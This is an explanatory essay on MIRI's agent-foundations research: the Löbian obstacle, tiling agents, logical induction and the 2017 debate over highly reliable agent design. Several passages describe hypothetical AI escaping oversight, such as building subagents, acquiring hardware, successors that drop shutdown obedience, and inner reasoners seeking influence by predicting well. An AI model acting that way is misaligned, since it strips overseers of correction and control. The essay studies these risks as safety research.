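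An agent faces a small version of the problem whenever it stops to think. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to spend another minute on a move. The player can't predict its exact thoughts, but it wouldn't spend the minute if it expected to use it trying to lose. In *Vingean Reflection*, which MIRI's *New report* announced in January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares asked how an AI could reason reliably about its future versions even if they were far more intelligent.

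The risks of successive rewrites add up, so the more changes an AI will make to itself, the more reliable its reasoning about them has to be. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, an AI that changes itself a billion times can allow a risk of only about one in 100 billion per change, which is too low for ordinary testing to establish. Soares and Fallenstein started with formal logic because people already use it when they want extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. A bounded task may not need that much reliability, since an AI that needs only ten changes can allow a risk of one in a thousand for each.

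### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the problem in a mathematical model. The 2013 post announcing their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which would approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that one agent in such a model trusts another if it can prove that whatever the other concludes will be true.

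In a simple version, an agent takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal G. It works in a theory T, a set of axioms such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write □P for "T proves P". The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory, so the successor will take an action b only if T proves "if b, then G". The first agent does not know which b the successor will choose. To approve it in the obvious way, the agent must therefore prove, for every b,

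□(b → G) → (b → G)

For example, it must prove that if the successor finds a proof that warming the vat keeps the cells alive, then warming the vat does keep them alive. But Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, shows that if T proves □P → P, then T also proves P. The system would therefore prove that warming the vat keeps the cells alive, whether or not that is true.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P but does not prove P. Then adding "not P" to T gives a consistent theory, T′. T′ contains both □P → P and "not P", so it proves "not □P", meaning that T does not prove P. But if T does not prove P, then T′ is consistent, so T′ has proved its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out, so T must prove P.

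Let P be "if the AI boils the vat, the cells survive". An agent that trusts its successor's proofs can prove P, and it can prove the same about any other action. Every action then passes the agent's test, including the ones that kill the cells. If the agent trusts its successor about all statements, not just those about its goal, P can be "0 = 1", and a theory that proves "0 = 1" can prove any statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

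Requiring a safety proof for each change does not remove the obstacle, since the model already requires one. The agent could still prove a simple program safe by checking what it does. For example, the maker of a calculator can prove that its program adds correctly without first proving that everything T proves is true. Limited memory does not help much either, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners that can use only proofs up to a certain length.

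*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects that the same argument applies to an agent reasoning about itself, and compares this to the problem of induction. The first agent acts on its own proofs even though it cannot prove that they are true, so it is unclear why it should demand more of its successor. This is a good objection to treating the obstacle as a prediction that real AIs will be unable to improve themselves, since people trust their own future thinking without such a proof and an AI might do the same. It is weaker as a solution, because the rule "trust anything that reasons as I do" gives the wrong answer whenever the agent's own reasoning is faulty, and every successor then inherits the faults.

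MIRI compared its work to the theory of chess and to probability theory. Engineers use probability theory to check whether a system has assigned some possibility a probability of zero, which would prevent it from ever learning that the possibility is true. A theory of reflective stability might similarly let them check which parts of its own thinking a system would replace if it could.

### A descending chain of theories

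The standard way round the obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and for each k let

T₍ₖ₊₁₎ = T₍ₖ₎ plus, for every statement P, "if T₍ₖ₎ proves P, then P"

Löb's theorem does not interfere, because no theory in the chain has to prove its own soundness. An AI that starts with T₃ can build a successor that uses T₂, and so on down to T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can still grow strawberries, but it cannot approve another successor in this way. Anyone who accepts that the axioms of T₀ are true has good reason to accept the whole chain.

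*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post by Yudkowsky, describes this loss of strength at each step as undesirable. It is much less of a problem for a bounded task, because if an AI needs at most n successors in sequence, its makers can start it with Tₙ and the chain will be long enough. This is an inference from the mathematics of the chain, and it holds only if the task really has such a limit. The loss of strength would hardly matter in the laboratory, because Peano arithmetic already covers nearly all the calculation that engineers do.

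The limit applies to the length of a line of successors, not to their total number. If an AI builds 1,000 helpers, all of them can use the theory one level below its own. If each helper builds 1,000 more, and each of those does the same, the third generation contains a billion helpers but only three levels have been used. The AI's makers don't have to guess n exactly, because they could start it with a theory that contains the entire chain, and it could choose a level for its first successor once it knew more about the job.

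But a sovereign could also start very high. If it replaced itself 1,000 times a second for a trillion years, it would need about 3 × 10²² levels, a number that is easy to write down. Needing fewer levels is therefore a smaller advantage for a bounded task than it first appears. The chain is unsatisfying for a sovereign mainly because its successors are supposed to be better reasoners, and nothing about the world explains why each should have a weaker logic.

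Agents that can trust their successors indefinitely have a different problem, which MIRI's researchers called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is for somebody to press a button eventually. It can reason that it need not press the button itself, because its successor will either press it or make sure that a later one does. Every successor can reason the same way, so the button is never pressed. A deadline prevents this. If the button must be pressed by Friday, the agent running on Friday afternoon has no successor to leave it to. The bounded task has a clearer advantage here, since a sovereign may have many goals with no natural deadline.

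### Trust without a loss of strength

One attempt to stop the decline, parametric polymorphism, replaces the numbered levels with κ, an unspecified whole number. If a successor proves a statement about κ, its maker may conclude only that the statement holds for κ − 1. This keeps the margin of safety while letting both agents use the same theory. In *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, people disagree about how much this achieves. One person suggested that the chain is still effectively finite, because some agent will eventually discover that κ is too small for another step. The reply was that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always approve a successor.

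The first agents that could provably tile were satisficers, which accept any action that achieves the goal. Next came meliorizers, which accept a plan only if it improves on some fallback. Neither searches for the best possible plan. This is a serious limitation for a sovereign, which has to weigh many good outcomes against one another, but a single task may require only something like a satisficer.

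In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented part of this work in HOL4, a program that helps people construct proofs in higher-order logic (HOL) and checks them. They built a model of HOL inside HOL and showed how to make a statement mean the same thing inside the model and outside it. Anything HOL can prove is true in the model, so if HOL proves a statement of the right kind, the statement is also true outside.

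The construction does not avoid the limit set by Löb's theorem. It assumes a large cardinal, an infinite size that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove any set has. HOL needs this assumption to prove that HOL without it is sound, much as T₁ proves that T₀ is sound. By assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, Fallenstein and Kumar could extend the method to implement model polymorphism, which MIRI describes as an approach to machine self-verification.

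Kumar then led a follow-on project with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on the risks of AI. In comments that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI said the project had been slow because parts of HOL were unpolished. The project aimed to find out whether the ideas had problems in practice and to encourage work on better theorem provers. That work is useful, but it is far from producing an AI that decides whether to install a new mind.

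### Probability instead of proof

Real agents are almost never certain, so another approach is to replace proof with probability. Christiano proposed a system that assigns a probability P(φ) to every mathematical statement φ, including statements about its own probabilities. It obeys the rule

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

In words, the system is certain of any true range for one of its own probabilities, provided that the probability lies strictly between the endpoints. The statement G, defined as "P(G) is less than 1", shows why this condition is needed. If P(G) were below 1, say 0.9, the system would be certain that P(G) was less than 1. That is what G states, so P(G) would be 1, which is a contradiction. P(G) must therefore be exactly 1. The system itself believes that P(G) is above 0.999, and above 0.999999, but still below 1, so its error about P(G) is smaller than any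 positive number.

Systems that obey this rule exist mathematically, but no computer could run one exactly. Soares and Fallenstein noted that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics.

In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano studied reflective oracles, imaginary devices that have nothing to do with Bostrom's question-answering AIs. A reflective oracle answers questions about what any program will probably do, even a program that consults the oracle. Imagine a program that asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then outputs the opposite of what the answer suggests. The oracle escapes the contradiction by answering at random, so the program outputs each number half the time. This lets agents reason about others as powerful as themselves, but a successor is supposed to be more powerful. No ordinary computer can be a reflective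 oracle either. (Logical induction, which MIRI published in 2016, is a computable way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, and it comes to trust its own later beliefs.)

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. It might not apply because such an agent can trust a successor's advice without having to accept a plan before hearing that advice. For example, an AI could think a heating plan 60 per cent likely to work, and 99 per cent likely if it learns that a reliable successor recommends the plan. But Armstrong did not prove that such agents would tile, and the absence of one obstacle does not guarantee that an agent's goals will last.

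Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a policy in advance and does not reconsider it after each observation. Suppose the strawberry AI needs a chemical from a supplier who can predict its behaviour and will deliver only if the AI is going to pay afterwards. An agent that reconsiders will see no benefit in paying once it has the chemical, and the supplier foresees this and does not deliver. Before placing the order, the agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to make that change.

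### Learned systems and unasked-for changes

These theorems concern agents with an explicit goal and a known rule for choosing actions, so they do not establish what would happen if a trained neural network changed itself. Developers cannot yet identify a language model's goal from its weights or check that the model follows such a rule. The results could still become relevant if a future model behaved like an expected-utility maximiser, but someone would have to show that it did.

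Formal proof is more immediately useful for the software around a model. Language models can now propose changes to a program along with proofs that the changes preserve chosen properties, and a small checker that the model cannot alter can accept or reject each change. For example, the checker could require that every order to the laboratory passes through a program that monitors the stop button. The Löbian obstacle does not arise because the checker verifies one stated property and does not rely on a successor's reasoning being sound in general. But nobody knows how to write "still willing to stop" as a property of the model's weights that could be checked this way.

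That missing property matters more for a task AI than the strength of its logic. Soares and Fallenstein warn that a very intelligent system could acquire hardware, alter its software or create subagents, leaving its programmers with little control over it. A tiling theorem ensures that a successor keeps its maker's goal, whether or not the programmers got that goal right. If the goal does not include obeying the shutdown button, an agent that tiles perfectly will build successors whose goal also leaves it out. The button-indifferent AI correctly predicted what the disobedient robots would do and still preferred them.

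The descending chain could itself serve as a safeguard for a task AI that acts only on proofs in its assigned theory. If the AI started with T₃, it would run out of approvals after three successors. An AI that could also act on experience or a good guess would have other ways to justify a fourth successor.

### What each kind of system needs

A KANSI system has the least need for a theory of reflective stability. It does not have to approve a smarter successor, and people can check simple helper programs one at a time. It has to rely on its own future reasoning, but so does any machine that plans, and existing systems do this without solving the Löbian obstacle. Keeping it from building complex helpers is harder. According to LessWrong's entry on KANSI, this might require solutions along the lines of corrigibility. A theory of reflective stability could help the developers identify when the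 AI would have an incentive to build such helpers, but it is not clearly necessary for one bounded task.

A task AI that modifies itself needs some assurance about its successors, though probably not a general solution to the Löbian obstacle. In the formal model, a finite chain is enough. Outside it, strong evidence could justify a few changes, particularly if people examine each new version before it runs. The AI must also have corrigibility that survives every change, including changes nobody requested. The tiling results do not solve this even in theory, because they show how to preserve a goal but not how to give the AI one that makes it accept correction.

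The case for the full theory is strongest for a sovereign. A sovereign may change itself any number of times after its makers have given up control, so trust that holds only for a limited number of successors, or only while somebody checks them, would not be enough. It also has to preserve something close to everything people value, and to compare outcomes under uncertainty. The proof-based agents made such comparisons badly, and Demski and colleagues were still working on the problem in 2025.

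## 2014 to 2016: whether the system needed a theory of logical uncertainty

A task AI that never builds a successor still has to act before it has worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Suppose the strawberry-copying AI has a program that simulates cell growth. It knows the code and the starting temperature, which determine the result, but the simulation takes a week and the AI must decide today how to treat the cells. Soares and Fallenstein thought that almost all practical reasoning involved this kind of uncertainty, including any attempt to predict the consequences of a plan. They concluded that a highly reliable AI must be trustworthy when it reasons under logical uncertainty, and that this required a better theory.

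### A digit nobody has computed

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a probability of one in ten to the claim that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it assumes that she already knows every consequence of her beliefs. Under the theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The axioms of arithmetic imply the digit's value, so anyone who is certain of the axioms has to give the claim a probability of one if the digit is a 7 and zero if it is not.

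*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950, 15 years before he described the intelligence explosion. In a seminar on the work, Garrabrant and colleagues contrasted an unseen roll of a ten-sided die with the tenth digit of √10. The probability that the die shows a 7 stays at 10 per cent however long one thinks about it. For the digit, the probability of a 7 should start at 10 per cent, fall to perhaps 1 per cent after a day's thought, and end at zero, without any new observation.

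One repair is to let the reasoner break the rule until she has proved that A implies B. This lets her answer one in ten, but gives her no reason to prefer that to one in two.

The difficult part of logical uncertainty is assigning sensible probabilities to claims before finding a proof. A program could easily become certain of every theorem in the long run. It could give every claim a probability of zero, list all possible proofs one by one, and change a claim's probability to 1 when it reached a proof of that claim. But until then it would be just as confident that the digit was not a 7 as that it was not a 3.

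### Prices on sentences

MIRI (2016) reports that its researcher Scott Garrabrant came up with a solution on his walk to work. It treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10 per cent. Each day the reasoner sets new prices and must buy or sell shares at those prices. Meanwhile a slow process, such as a theorem prover, outputs theorems one by one.

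The traders are programs that bet against these prices. On day n, a trader receives the prices up to that day and places its orders. Its running time may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Most sentences have no proof yet, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. The definition therefore considers every way of labelling sentences true or false that basic logic and the theorems published so far have not ruled out. Call each of these a plausible world. If Tᵢ stands for the trader's orders on day i, including the cash it paid or received, then its net worth in world W on day n is

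W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all the worlds still plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader can gain without limit while risking only a bounded amount. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) call this bounded risk "finite risk tolerance" in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

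A market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day is not a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. After nine days with no published proof, the trader has spent $4.50, and there is still a plausible world in which its shares are worthless. If a proof appears on day ten, its ten shares, which cost $5, are worth $10 in every plausible world. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and it never stood to lose more than $4.50.

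A trader can also profit without learning which claim is true. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two claims is true, but never shows which. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

### Why such prices exist

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can produce prices that no such trader exploits. Their algorithm begins with a single trader and looks for prices at which that trader cannot gain. It adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, then limits the result to between $0 and $1. The algorithm needs prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged.

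For example, suppose a trader buys 0.6 − p shares when the price is p dollars. The adjusted price is then always 60 cents, so the adjustment leaves a price of 60 cents unchanged, and at that price the trader buys nothing. If a trader instead always buys one share, the adjustment pushes the price up to $1, where the trader pays a dollar for something worth at most a dollar. When there are many sentences, suitable prices still exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. A computer may only be able to find fractions close to these prices, but it can get close enough that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and therefore at most a dollar in total.

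There are infinitely many traders, so the algorithm merges them into one. It scales down each trader's orders to keep its losses within a fixed budget, then adds the orders together, giving less weight to traders further down the list. If any one trader could gain without limit, the merged trader could too, because the weighted losses of all the others total at most $2. But the algorithm sets prices so that the merged trader gains at most $1, so no trader can gain without limit.

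The proof needs traders' orders to change continuously with price because of sentences such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which they did neither. A trader whose orders change continuously, and who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, must do neither at some price in between. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach 50 cents.

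### What the prices come to reflect

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes much longer on each new input, and nobody can prove that it never outputs anything else. If the price of "on input n it outputs 0, 1 or 2" repeatedly fell below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait until somebody had run the program on that input, collect a dollar and start again, making at least 5 cents each time. So the prices must eventually stay above 95 cents, and the same argument works for any price below $1. Once n is large enough, a logical inductor is nearly certain of the nth sentence by day n, even if checking it takes centuries.

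Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones. For the strawberry AI, the program might control the vat's heating, and the sentences might state that the program never chooses a temperature that kills the cells.

A trader has enough time to compute the nth digit of π by day n, so the paper instead uses digits at positions that grow with the Ackermann function. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too long to write out. If a share in "this digit is a 7" usually cost 8 cents, buying one for each of 1,000 digits would cost $80, and about 100 of them would pay a dollar each, for a profit of about $20. At 12 cents, a trader could make as much by selling. Neither buying nor selling is profitable at 10 cents, so the price settles there, provided that no efficient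 method can pick out the sevens.

The prices are also well calibrated. About 80 per cent of sentences priced near 80 cents turn out to be true, provided that the proportion settles to a limit. It may not settle if, for example, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block has its own distant digit of π, with every sentence in the block true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. The right probability for each sentence is 50 per cent, but after a long block of true sentences that forecast looks badly wrong, because most of the sentences so far have been true.

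Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80 per cent" claims come true too rarely can raise the proportion by also giving 80 per cent to some claims it knows are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proved the stronger result that no efficient rule, even one that uses the prices themselves, can pick out a series of claims whose prices are consistently too high or too low, again if the proportion of true claims approaches a limit.

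They had collected 17 properties that people wanted from such a reasoner, and designed the algorithm to meet only two: a computer can run it, and efficient traders cannot exploit it. Ten of the others followed from these. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning, though it does not show that an AI's makers need it.

### Guarantees without dates

The theorems do not specify how long prices take to rise, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computer program could supply the dates in general. Suppose a program could give, for every theorem and every price below $1, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. People could then find out whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while watching its price, because an unprovable sentence's price would eventually be too low after one of the given dates. No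 program can determine provability for every sentence of arithmetic.

The logical induction criterion is particularly awkward for a bounded task because it concerns only what happens over an infinite series of days. One could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, so an AI that must finish its strawberry by Friday might have only nonsense prices to use. Although a deadline prevented the procrastination paradox, it leaves this AI without the criterion's guarantee.

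MIRI announced the algorithm in September 2016 as "computable (though inefficient)", which understates how slow it is. To set one day's prices, it tries lists of fractions one at a time and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences the traders want to trade. With just 100 sentences, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to check for each list.

### What one engineering job requires

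A chess program faces logical uncertainty whenever it cannot search the whole tree of moves, so it searches part of the tree and estimates the rest. In 2017 Jessica Taylor cited tree search as an algorithm that already handled part of this problem without a full theory and had apparently caused no trouble so far. She thought it conceivable that later algorithms would handle more of the problem in the same way. Tree search also includes a way to choose which moves to analyze further, whereas a logical inductor has no method for choosing what to compute.

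Similarly, the strawberry AI could use a fast approximation of its slow simulation, compare the results with some full runs, and learn how far to trust the approximation. Ordinary statistics provides the kind of guarantee that logical induction lacks. If the cells survive in all of 3,000 randomly chosen full runs, the operators can be 95 per cent confident that the cells would die in fewer than one such run in a thousand.

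A planner that compares 1,000 ways of heating the vat and picks the one with the best estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Logical induction's stronger result is closer to what a planner needs, because it covers claims that a rule selects by their prices. For a single job, though, the operators could run the full simulation on the winning plan before using it. They would need something better if the AI had to make thousands of choices that nobody had time to check.

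Soares's reason for wanting a theory was more general. Replying to Taylor, he said he expected that people could build highly capable systems without understanding good reasoning, but that such systems would be much harder to align. People who did understand it would be better equipped to design an AI whose important reasoning they could see. Neither this reason nor the 2014 agenda's discussion of the subject includes an example of a particular accident that a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent. The agenda argues that an AI should reason reliably under logical uncertainty because it will do so nearly all the time. That is a fair argument for reliability, but a chess program can be reliable without the theory.

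### A formula, a standard or a concept

The makers of a task AI might want a formula they could program, a standard they could test their system against, or a concept that helped them understand what it was doing. Logical induction does not give them a usable formula, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it to. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which weighs hypotheses in the way MIRI imagined for its Jupiter-sized computer. No real computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but there are practical related methods that combine the advice of many predictors and give more weight to those that do well.

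The criterion is only partly useful as a standard. No finite record of an AI's probabilities could violate it, so operators cannot use it as a pass-or-fail test. They could, however, use individual trades as checks. Suppose the AI gives a 70 per cent probability that a plan will work and a 45 per cent probability that it will fail. Someone who sold the AI one share in each outcome, with each share paying $1 if its outcome occurred, would receive $1.15 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happened. Operators could run thousands of checks like this without knowing anything about cell growth. Passing them would show only that the probabilities were consistent, since an AI certain that every plan would work would also pass.

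Logical induction is most useful as a concept. It precisely defines what it means to have reasonable beliefs about unproved claims, and shows how many simple programs, each able to spot one kind of mistake, can together produce good probabilities for claims that none of them could assess alone. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that engineers could relate practical algorithms to it, as they already relate some machine-learning methods to Bayesian inference. That would be easiest for a system built from known algorithms. If the reasoning took place inside a trained network, someone would first have to find whatever in the network corresponded to the prices and traders.

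Opinions of logical induction differed from the start. Soares had named five big open problems in 2015 and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In October 2016 he counted logical induction as serious progress on two, maybe three. MIRI also reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered it important and theoretically interesting, while Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to it. Open Philanthropy's advisers did not think logical uncertainty was likely to matter for safety. Aaronson and the advisers could both be right, since a task AI might not need a result that is important mathematically.

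### What logical induction leaves open

It might still be possible to predict how long an inductor's prices will take to settle for some claims. The impossibility proof covers a rule that works for every theorem, so it does not exclude useful time limits for a narrower class, such as claims about programs with a known maximum running time. Garrabrant and colleagues left open how much slower an inductor would have to run for its prices to settle sooner.

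Soares and Fallenstein call a harder problem logical counterfactuals. Suppose two identical copies of the strawberry AI each run a laboratory on a shared power supply, and each must choose full or half power. If both choose half, each grows eight batches of cells. If one chooses full and the other half, the first grows ten and the second grows two. If both choose full, the supply keeps failing and each grows three. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will prefer full power, because ten is more than eight and three is more than two. But the copies run the same code and will choose alike, so both choose full power and grow three batches each when they could have grown eight.

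To do better, a copy has to consider what would follow if its code chose half power. If the code in fact chooses full power, that supposition is logically impossible, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. It is also unclear how similar two programs have to be for this reasoning to apply. The other AI might run the same method in a different programming language, or make the same choice only 98 per cent of the time. A logical inductor can estimate what a program will do, but Garrabrant and colleagues were unsure how well their approach handled questions about what would follow if the program did something else.

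Taylor thought a task AGI might avoid some problems in decision theory. Its makers could avoid this one by having a single controller divide the power between the laboratories. A sovereign would have less opportunity to avoid such problems, because it would have to deal with other agents that base their choices on predictions of what it will do.

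## 2017: the dispute over what the theory was for

By 2017 MIRI's researchers had made real progress on logical uncertainty, but they had not named an accident that a theory of it would prevent. Even people who shared their fears about AI wanted to know how the work would help anyone build a safe system. Early that year Taylor wrote down what she took to be the main argument for highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the search within agent foundations for a principled description of how an AI should reason and decide. The argument starts from pivotal acts.

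### From pivotal acts to catastrophe

By "good consequentialist reasoning" Taylor meant what people do when they predict how others will behave, carry out a plan that takes years, or work out how to write a program. Her argument has five steps:

1. The first AI systems able to perform a pivotal act will use good consequentialist reasoning.
2. The usual way of developing AI will not produce this reasoning at the top level, where designers understand the algorithm.
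3. It will therefore appear only in subsystems, which designers do not understand.
4. Reasoning that arises in a subsystem comes with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
5. The first systems able to perform a pivotal act will therefore have the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe.

The third step follows from the first two. Someone who gives each of the other four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 41 per cent chance.

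Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led her to write the argument down, doubted the first step most. AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves but has no conception of consequences in the physical world, and he thought the first AI able to perform a pivotal act might also reason well only within certain domains. This did not entirely reassure him, because an AI that misbehaved within a broad enough domain could still do great harm. Taylor was also somewhat sceptical of this step. She thought it depended on how much of an advantage general reasoning would give a project, and whether careful projects would have some other advantage, such as more money.

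Another commenter thought the first step unnecessary because people and AI would probably perform the first pivotal act together, with the people doing any long-range planning the AI could not. But people who plan bring their own goals, so the fourth step no longer applies to the planning. The main drawback is that human planners need a lot of time and may plan much less well than a superintelligent AI would.

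Taylor and Cotton-Barratt both thought the second step might or might not hold. It now looks right for large language models, whose ability to plan lies in their learned weights.

Cotton-Barratt was torn about the fourth step. He expected training to push an AI's goal towards something reasonable, but one of Taylor's examples surprised him. Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction treats programs as hypotheses, and some of those programs contain intelligent reasoners. A reasoner that wants influence can get it by predicting well, whatever it plans to do later, so its good predictions are no evidence that its goal is harmless. But the example assumes vastly more computation than anyone has, and training a network on one set of data is very different from searching through all possible programs.

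As for the last step, Cotton-Barratt thought catastrophe quite likely if the systems were extremely powerful and less likely if they were not. Taylor replied that any system able to perform a pivotal act would be extremely powerful. He answered that an act that makes the world safe might become possible before one that destroys it. A limited AI of the kind MIRI wanted could fit into that gap, if the gap exists. (He also wondered whether any single system would ever be able to perform such an act, and Taylor agreed that the idea mostly makes sense in a local takeoff.)

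Soares corrected Taylor's account of what the theory was for. She had described MIRI as believing that good reasoning has a small core, that theorists can find it, and that the core matters for building capable AI. Soares agreed that good reasoning has a short description, but he wanted the theory for transparency rather than capability. He said he would be less worried "by a decent margin" if nobody could build a highly capable AI without this knowledge, presumably because anyone who built a dangerously capable AI would then have learned something about alignment.

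### What a task AGI might leave out

Taylor was not immediately sure where a task AGI fitted into this argument. She thought it was appealing mainly because it made some parts of the problem easier, since its makers might avoid some decision theory and keep its subsystems small.

How much work this saves depends on the task. An AI that grows a strawberry in a locked laboratory would have few other agents to bargain with, so its makers could probably do without a theory of how agents should respond to one another's predictions. Keeping the subsystems small looks harder, since today's language models get most of their ability from a single very large network.

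She also listed HRAD as one of several possible routes to safety. People could do the long-range reasoning themselves and use AI as a tool, hope that the parts of AI they understood would continue to account for most of its capability, or follow Christiano in trying to align a system whose reasoning was messy. She knew of no clean argument that decision theory and MIRI's other chosen topics were the right place to look for a theory of good reasoning. Even a system with perfectly transparent reasoning would still need the right objective.

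### Dewey's estimates

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, tried to quantify HRAD's value the same year. He and others had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed cases for the research before he settled on a simple one. This case was that advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. If its builders have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason, the argument went, they will make many design mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic.

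Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be disastrous. But he gave HRAD only about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI by the time anyone could build advanced AI, even if the work became highly mature. For this estimate, he assumed that people did relatively little other alignment research.

Dewey based his view partly on the record of similar theories. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in it. The closest example was AIXI, the formal version of the score-maximising machine that MIRI imagined running on a computer the size of Jupiter. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired them, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. Researchers might be able to describe a neural network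 as an approximation of Solomonoff's method without learning anything about how the network will fail.

Dewey also gave weight to the opinions of AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had shown five HRAD papers to seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers, and concluded that the work had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research. The reviewers might have undervalued the work because MIRI was outside the universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. Dewey believed that philosophers had undervalued MIRI's decision theory in this way, and he considered that theory a significant advance. But AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, so he did not think they were ignoring HRAD only because it came from MIRI.

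His estimate fell to about 10 per cent once he considered what other researchers might achieve. Together, the two figures imply that other work would have made HRAD unnecessary in half the cases where it would have helped on its own.

The alternative he liked best, which owed a lot to Christiano, was "learning to reason from humans". Researchers usually train an AI to get good results and let it find its own way of getting them. Under this proposal, they would train it to reason in ways that match human examples or that humans approve of. With the strawberry AI, they would judge both the final strawberry and how the AI reasoned from a cloudy vat to a diagnosis and then to a remedy. It could reach a terrible plan only through a series of steps that people had endorsed, and it would not look for strange loopholes unless people endorsed doing so. It would also learn to consult someone in unfamiliar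 situations.

Dewey thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that other research, especially on AI that learns to reason from humans, was more promising than highly reliable agent design (HRAD). He admitted that his arguments were "pretty loose". He acknowledged that it might be much harder to make an AI far more powerful than a human if it has to use reasoning learned from humans, and that logical uncertainty or some other part of HRAD might be necessary.

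Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory himself, thought that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. He also argued that if human overseers forbid a technique because it seems dangerous, their AI may lose to one whose makers allow it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code, and that MIRI would run into many of the same difficulties. Dai's second objection matters less in the situation MIRI was planning for, because a project with a long lead and a single task could tolerate some loss of speed.

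Dewey still wanted somebody to do the work. Few other funders were likely to support it, and a 10 per cent chance of significantly helping with such a serious problem is worth a good deal. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to test whether his doubts were mistaken.

### Small mistakes made early

In his reply, Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary but changed the part about minor mistakes. He expected any large program to contain trivial bugs, and he did not think AGI code had to be bug-free or proven safe. He worried about early design choices that seem small but leave the finished system extremely hard to align.

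He compared them to a decision that the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of each piece of text with a zero, called a null terminator, instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. A program reading the text continues until it finds a zero. If the zero is missing, the program reads on into whatever is stored next in memory, which attackers can exploit. Decades later, the choice was still a major source of security holes.

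The example shows how long an early choice can last, but it supports the case for theory less well. Programmers in the 1970s understood both ways of storing text. They did not foresee how people would later attack software, and more mathematics about text would not obviously have helped them do so.

Soares thought a serious flaw was less likely to cause catastrophe than to produce a system that did not work, or one that its makers could see was misaligned but could not fix in a reasonable time. That last outcome is still dangerous for a project with a three-month lead, because a less careful rival may finish while the first team is looking for a fix.

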